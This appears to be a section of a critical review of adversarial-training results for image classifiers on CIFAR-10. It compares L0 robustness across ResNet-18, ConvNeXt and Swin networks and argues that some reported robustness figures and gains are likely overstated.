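
### Other networks and threat models

The choice of network affects L0 robustness more than the number of attack steps does. The table gives one-step results on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels for the ResNet-18, a small ConvNeXt and a small Swin Transformer, all of similar size.

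| Network | One-step sAT | One-step sTRADES | Fast-LS-L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 31.0% | 63.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.8% | 71.0% | 78.6% |
| Swin | 0.1% | 43.2% | 58.9% |

The ConvNeXt's 78.6% is 13 points above the best 20-step ResNet-18. If it holds up, it would be the highest 20-pixel result on CIFAR-10 so far, and Zhong and colleagues call it surprising. They report only the combined score, which does not show whether gradient attacks work on this network, so others should retest it with GRS or patches before building on it. The Swin Transformer does worse than the ResNet, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to transformers' difficulty with small datasets when they are not pre-trained.

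Zhong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 against attackers limited to a number of colour values instead of whole pixels. The training attack could change 360 values and the test attacks 60. The network classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly and 58.3% under the combined attacks. Random search can change only whole pixels, so it was limited to 20 of them, and it alone reduced accuracy to 58.5%. An attack that can spread its 60 values over 60 pixels should be clearly stronger, but the gradient attacks with this freedom reduced accuracy only to between 64.2% and 76.6%. They were therefore probably much weaker than the best possible attack, and the 58.3% likely overstates the network's robustness.

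Adding the same techniques to single-step training in the other norms gave smaller gains than under L0, where they raised robust accuracy from zero to 63%. Fast-EG-L1 rose from 45.4% to 49.2% at an L1 budget of 12. GradAlign rose from 60.2% to 63.1% under L2 and from 39.4% to 42.4% under L∞. But the L1 and L∞ baselines are weak. Jiang and colleagues had reported 50.27% for Fast-EG-L1 without any additions, and Pan and Yao measured 47.99% for GradAlign under L∞ with weight averaging. The gains therefore don't show that the techniques would improve the best single-step L1 or L∞ results.
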